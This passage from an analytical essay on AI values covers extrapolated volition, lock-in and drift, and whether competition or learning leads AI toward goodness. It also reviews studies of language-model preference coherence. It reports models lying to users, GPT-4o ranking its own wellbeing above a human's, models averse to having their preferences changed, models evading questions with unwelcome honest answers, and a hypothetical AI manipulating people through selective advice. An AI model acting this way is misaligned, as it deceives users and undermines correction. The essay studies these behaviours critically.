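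In August 2005 Goertzel suggested a compromise with collective volition. People would study the results of a first extrapolation, and a second extrapolation would then start from the people they had become. They would repeat this until successive results largely agreed for a few rounds. This suits Allbright's idea of growth by trial better than a single calculation does, because living people respond at every stage. But people who have read an official forecast of their own wishes may begin to conform to it, so the results might agree even if the first forecast was wrong. Goertzel offered the idea mainly for "intellectual stimulation and amusement", and thought an accurate extrapolator would be far harder to build than a superhuman AI.

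Hibbard wanted an AI to recognise human happiness and unhappiness, combine everyone's into a single value, and learn behaviour that raised that value over the long term. He wanted the AI and humanity to keep interacting, whereas he thought Yudkowsky wanted one calculation in advance. The AI could learn from this interaction what makes people happy, but not that anything besides happiness matters, so in that respect Hibbard's criterion is more rigid than Yudkowsky's.

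Allbright's objection was stronger when he asked what would guide Yudkowsky's AI while it was still learning. An AI must become very capable before it can extrapolate humanity's volition, and leaving the final answer to humanity does not give it the values it needs until then.

### Lock-in and drift

More recent writing on AI describes a similar choice between lock-in, which makes mistaken values permanent, and drift. In drift, values change by small steps, each acceptable to the people who take it, until little remains of what earlier people cared about. A detailed criterion raises the risk of lock-in, while a loose one raises the risk of drift. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series on how to improve the long-term future, considers it likely that lasting path-dependence will arrive soon. Its suggestions for keeping options open include "explicitly temporary commitments". An agreement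 with an expiry date, for example, lets people act now without binding everyone who comes later.

Some current proposals, made in a separate discussion and not in reply to Allbright, would fix the conditions for moral progress and leave its results open. The AI would act as a controller, somewhat like a thermostat, correcting society's departures from certain limits and otherwise leaving people alone. The limits might protect everyone's basic welfare, preserve independent judges and prevent anyone from permanently closing off other options. Within them, people could hold different values and change their minds. The AI would stay uncertain among moral views until evidence or argument gave it reason to favour some over others, and it would require stronger reasons for changes that were harder to reverse.

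At the lake, a controller might keep the fish stock above a safe minimum, stop any village from expelling another, and ensure that the villagers could reopen every decision. It would leave the choice between nets and lines to them. The villagers could abolish the spring feast, but the controller would record their reasons, and their grandchildren could bring it back. These instructions are easier to program than "increasing coherence", because a programmer can often check whether a decision is reversible or whether independent judges still exist.

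Somebody still has to choose the limits before launch. A mistake becomes permanent if nobody can change them afterwards, but if an approved procedure can change them, values may drift through it. The AI could also influence the villagers without crossing any limit that is easy to check. They would probably ask it for advice about the feast, and it could lead them to almost any decision by choosing which arguments and records to show them, while every vote remained free. A ban on manipulation would help only if the AI or its overseers could tell manipulation from good advice, and no sharp line separates the two.

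## Do growth and selection favour values people would endorse?

On 20 November 2002, Allbright and Brett Paatsch, a fellow subscriber to the Extropians list, argued about what happens to people's values if nobody fixes them in advance. Allbright had written that people can only manage a short-term approximation of "good", in line with local norms, and that nature will take care of the rest. Paatsch thought people would have to do better, because if current norms are the standard, every attempt to change them counts as bad. He added that other societies might come to regard "us" with the detachment people show towards chimpanzees. If such a society found a better basis for right and wrong, and became more coherent, it might be justified, "even by our standard!", in pushing everyone else aside.

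Allbright replied the same morning. He wrote that there is no universal moral truth, because morality always rests on local human values. But he thought the universe does have a direction, since positive-sum interactions everywhere move it toward greater intelligence, and he considered this good "by any high level measure I can imagine". When Paatsch asked whether might makes right, Allbright said that the mightier side naturally wins but "may or may not have the more useful moral position". About the more coherent group, he answered that this is always the case and added, "May the better side continue to win."

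It is hard to say what "better" means here. Allbright can't have meant that the better side is whichever side wins, because he has just allowed that the winners may have the less useful morality. That definition would also make his wish come true no matter what happens. He could have meant better by the values people hold today. The word "continue" then implies that such sides have usually won so far, and many people would agree. But people are poor judges of this, because they inherited many of their values from the winners. If the other sides had won, their descendants might be equally pleased with the result.

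Allbright's later definition gives a standard that doesn't depend on who wins. By this standard, the better side promotes more coherent values over a wider context, and a group that excludes its neighbours loses their experience. Paatsch's coherent group would therefore have a reason to include the others. This is a better answer than the one Allbright gave in 2002, but it leaves open whether inclusive groups tend to win. Allbright had already rejected the rule of always siding with the more "evolved" party, because it puts organised groups ahead of individuals and can be very dangerous in practice.

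### Progress with nobody left to enjoy it

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes how competition could eliminate everything people value while complexity and intelligence keep growing. He argues against what he calls the "Panglossian view", that because evolution has produced minds, language and science, it will probably go on producing good things. A draft was circulating by May 2001, before Allbright and Paatsch's exchange.

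One problem is that past success may have been luck. Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent observers evolve. All observers will then live on the other planets and see a long record of success. They would see the same record whether life's prospects were good or terrible.

Even a reliable trend could turn bad later. Bostrom imagines people who "upload", or run as software copies of their own brains. An upload can pay a specialist program to do its arithmetic, another to choose its words, and eventually one to make its decisions. Uploads who insist on doing these things themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. The economy could end up as an intricate network of unconscious programs, richer and cleverer than any society today but with nobody there to benefit.

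In another scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive work, because love, play and music no longer help anyone compete. People can spend time on these things now partly because wealth has grown faster than population. Uploads could double their numbers in days, far faster than any economy grows, until each earned barely enough to keep running.

A small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose 99% of the world's wealth belongs to people who spend some of their income on enjoyment, and their wealth grows by 3% a year. The other 1% belongs to people who reinvest everything, and their wealth grows by 5%. The two groups are equally rich after *t* years if

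0.01 × 1.05^t = 0.99 × 1.03^t,

which gives about 239 years. After another 239 years, the reinvestors own 99%. Nobody has stolen anything, and the people who enjoy themselves are much richer than when they started. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because most of the world's resources no longer go to anything worthwhile. He also doubts that such a minority could protect its property forever.

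Bostrom considers whether art and humour might survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. He doubts they would, because advanced beings could prove their qualities with less waste, just as borrowers already show lenders bank statements instead of expensive watches.

In the outsourcing story, every trade is voluntary and profitable, and the programs cooperate very well. Positive-sum interaction and growing intelligence, which Allbright took as signs of progress in 2002, can therefore occur in a world where no one experiences anything. Allbright can use his later definition to condemn that world, because it contains no experience that could count as context. But then selection doesn't reliably move in the direction he defines as moral. Bostrom argues against siding with whatever wins, since it wouldn't be good for a plague to kill every mammal,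 even though the plague would have proved fitter than the mammals.

Bostrom's remedy is to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising the ways of life that people value. No country could do this alone for long, because rivals that cared only about output would overtake it. The two villages have the same problem at the lake, where one village's restraint achieves little unless the other joins in. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It might be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that people everywhere enforce. A singleton could allow plenty of variety and experiment, but it could also become a permanent global tyranny. Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution will go well if left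 alone. He doesn't predict either of his scenarios or say that anyone should build a singleton now.

### When competition produces cooperation

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful about competition. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge points out that plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean, yet no single species has taken over. When one species spreads, others gain by specialising against it. Human kindness also came out of fierce competition, because a group whose members help each other can beat individuals who don't. Even anger and envy are useful, since they lead people to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful.

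A standard example from game theory shows when this works. Two agents get 3 points each in a round if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. In a single round, cheating scores more whatever the other agent does. If each round instead has a probability *p* of leading to another, and a victim never cooperates again, permanent cooperation scores 3/(1 − *p*) on average and cheating from the start scores 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation then does at least as well if *p* is 0.5 or more. This depends on the victim's ability to retaliate, because a cheat who could take 5 points in every round would always do better than by cooperating for 3.

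Millidge therefore includes rough equality of power among the conditions for competition to produce values that people would recognise. The agents must also have something to gain from one another, remember how others behaved, and communicate well. And they must be unable to calculate the best move in every situation, because rules such as "thou shalt not steal" are shortcuts for agents who can't. Millidge admits that AIs may not meet these conditions. Some could become far more powerful than others, and they might merge instead of trading, or work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them.

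Even if AIs cooperate with one another, they may leave people out. One commenter on the talk saw no good reason to expect machine coalitions to include humans, or even machines that have experiences. The commenter compared them to corporations, which keep agreements and have reputations but don't matter for their own sake. Another argued that agents who are friendly only because it benefits them will betray their allies as soon as it stops doing so. A third pointed to how humans have treated the other beings on the planet. One respondent, apparently Millidge, conceded much of this, accepting that cooperation among AIs "doesn't have to involve humans", but maintained that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution.

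Allbright's account of cooperation has the same limit. Positive-sum exchange explains why people of similar strength treat each other well, but it gives the strong little reason to include anyone who has nothing to offer them. Chimpanzees are in roughly this position among humans, a comparison Paatsch made.

### Whether AI models have learned what is good

Intelligence might also lead to goodness through learning, without competition. In *Dialogue* (2026), davidad, the online name of a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, debates this idea with Gabriel Alfour, whose projects help people coordinate on slowing AI. davidad believes goodness is a "natural abstraction", a concept that many different minds would arrive at because it fits reality. He thinks the leading language models grasped it somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In his view, the most efficient way to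 become strategically capable turned out to involve learning nearly all human concepts and finding more coherent versions of them. Allbright's theory gives reason to hope for something similar.

davidad doesn't expect this from every kind of AI. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a conversation with the interviewer Vals, he says it is crucial that today's models absorb human literature before they begin to optimise for goals. AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself, shows that training can also produce a skilled optimiser with no morals. He still sees a 5–8% risk that things go badly, and considers that unacceptable. His theory of ethics also has a contest in it, since he holds that the ethical ways of living are those favoured by the "largest coalition" of minds across all possible worlds. As with Allbright's "better side", someone could ask what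 makes the largest coalition right.

Alfour thinks neither humans nor language models have discovered such an abstraction. He says models contradict themselves on moral questions depending on the prompt, and regularly lie to him. davidad agrees that they often deceive users, but compares them to a student who has grasped calculus and still makes mistakes in the exam. Alfour answers that if morality were like calculus, it would have a standard definition and whole classes of solved problems, whereas people still disagree about abortion and euthanasia. davidad replies that people could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone formally defined an integral.

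Their deeper disagreement is about evidence. davidad became confident again over a year of talking to models about goodness, which he says question-and-answer tests can't capture at all. Alfour thinks that anyone, however intelligent, who spends that long with a model picks up its associations and tastes. Long experience may well reveal things that tests miss, but davidad's evidence can't settle the disagreement because it comes from the process Alfour distrusts. A commenter raises the simpler worry that a model may know what "good" means and not care.

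### Measuring coherence

Coherence is easier to test than goodness. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally repeated each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because models without a clear preference often choose the same letter regardless of order.

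They then treated the value of each outcome as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². This gives the probability that a model prefers *x* to *y*:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the higher-valued outcome 84% of the time. The preferences count as coherent if one set of numbers, fitted to some of the choices, can predict the others.

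Larger models had firmer preferences, and the fitted numbers predicted their choices better. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. They named their highest-valued option in more than 60% of their answers to open-ended questions.

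Some of these coherent preferences were ugly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christians' lives. It put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues inferred these rates by fitting a curve, U = a ln N + b, to the value the model gave to *N* lives of each kind and comparing the curves, rather than by asking for the rates directly. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, although this doesn't show that they would resist such a change. More reassuringly, they tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force.

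Later studies support part of this. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the remaining choices on average, but it reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate study of actual choices that found only moderate coherence.

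The main criticism comes from Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 outcomes, mostly wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and compared all seven with the same 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent values should never choose a stronger version less often than a weaker one. On average, models passed this test in only 59.5% of cases, even though they ranked the versions correctly about 97% of the time when they compared them directly. Scores did not rise steadily with size in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, but reasoning before answering helped:

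| GPT-5.4 version | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is harsh because a model fails if its choices dip even slightly at any step, and most models' choices did follow a rising trend. It is also lenient towards a model that ignores the differences between versions, which would always pass because its choices would never dip. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the top score of 80.1% although its choices changed little from one version to the next. Models therefore seem to have a rough order of preference but often depart from it in small ways, and it is less certain that making them larger fixes this.

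### What a coherent ranking leaves out

Allbright meant more by coherence than a ranking of preferences without cycles. A villager may consistently rank this year's catch above the children's livelihood, but the two wishes still conflict.

The experiments also didn't measure context. Larger models may have learned from more human experience, but nobody gave the Americans or Christians whose lives GPT-4o discounted a chance to challenge its ranking. The test of scope was narrow too. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models value some situations for what they are likely to lead to, but they tested this only one step ahead. The results of the models' choices never affected the models, so their values did not face the repeated trial that Allbright considered essential. He could fairly say that GPT-4o's preferences are coherent over too narrow a context, but the study does show that values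 can become more coherent without becoming ones that people would endorse.

For AI models, much of the selection happens in training. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Developers could use the same method to instil much worse values. They may also favour traits without intending to. The models that Wang and colleagues tested avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. On their figures, a model would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. The study doesn't establish the cause, but a model could easily learn this habit if its developers rewarded it for pleasing users.

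A fuller test of Allbright's view would follow groups of agents through many rounds in which they live with the consequences of their choices and meet newcomers with different values. Researchers could then see which values survived and ask people who took no part whether they endorse those values.
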